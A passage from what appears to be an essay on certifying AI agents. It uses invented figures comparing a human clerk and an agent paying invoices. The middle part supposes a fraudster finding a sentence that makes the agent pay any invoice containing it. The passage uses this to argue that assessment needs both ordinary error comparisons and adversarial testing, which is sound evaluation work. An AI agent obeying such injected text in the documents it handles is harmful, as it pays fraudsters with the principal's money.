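None of these schemes requires an assessor to check whether an agent does a job as well as a person would. That comparison is harder because a general-purpose agent doesn't match any single profession, but an assessor could still make it one task at a time, much as the AMA would authorise medical AI one function at a time.

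Consider a company that makes 100,000 payments a year and also receives 200 fraudulent invoices. These figures are invented.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments made wrongly | 100 | 50 |
| Fraudulent invoices paid | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 110 | 54 |

The agent makes about half as many mistakes as the clerk. Suppose a fraudster then discovers a sentence that makes the agent pay any invoice containing it, and sends 200 more invoices with that sentence before anyone notices. The agent pays all of them, which brings its total to 254 mistakes. The clerk still falls for 5 per cent of fraudulent invoices, so the clerk pays ten of the new ones, for a total of 120.

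AIUC-1's tests might find the dangerous sentence, but they wouldn't show that the agent is otherwise more accurate than the clerk. A simple comparison of error rates would show that, but could miss the sentence. An assessor needs both findings, and could get them by giving clerks and the agent the same mix of ordinary and fraudulent invoices, then letting skilled attackers try to deceive each of them. The result would apply only to paying invoices with the tools and limits the assessor tested. Before relying on the same agent's code, a buyer would need to see it compared with programmers.
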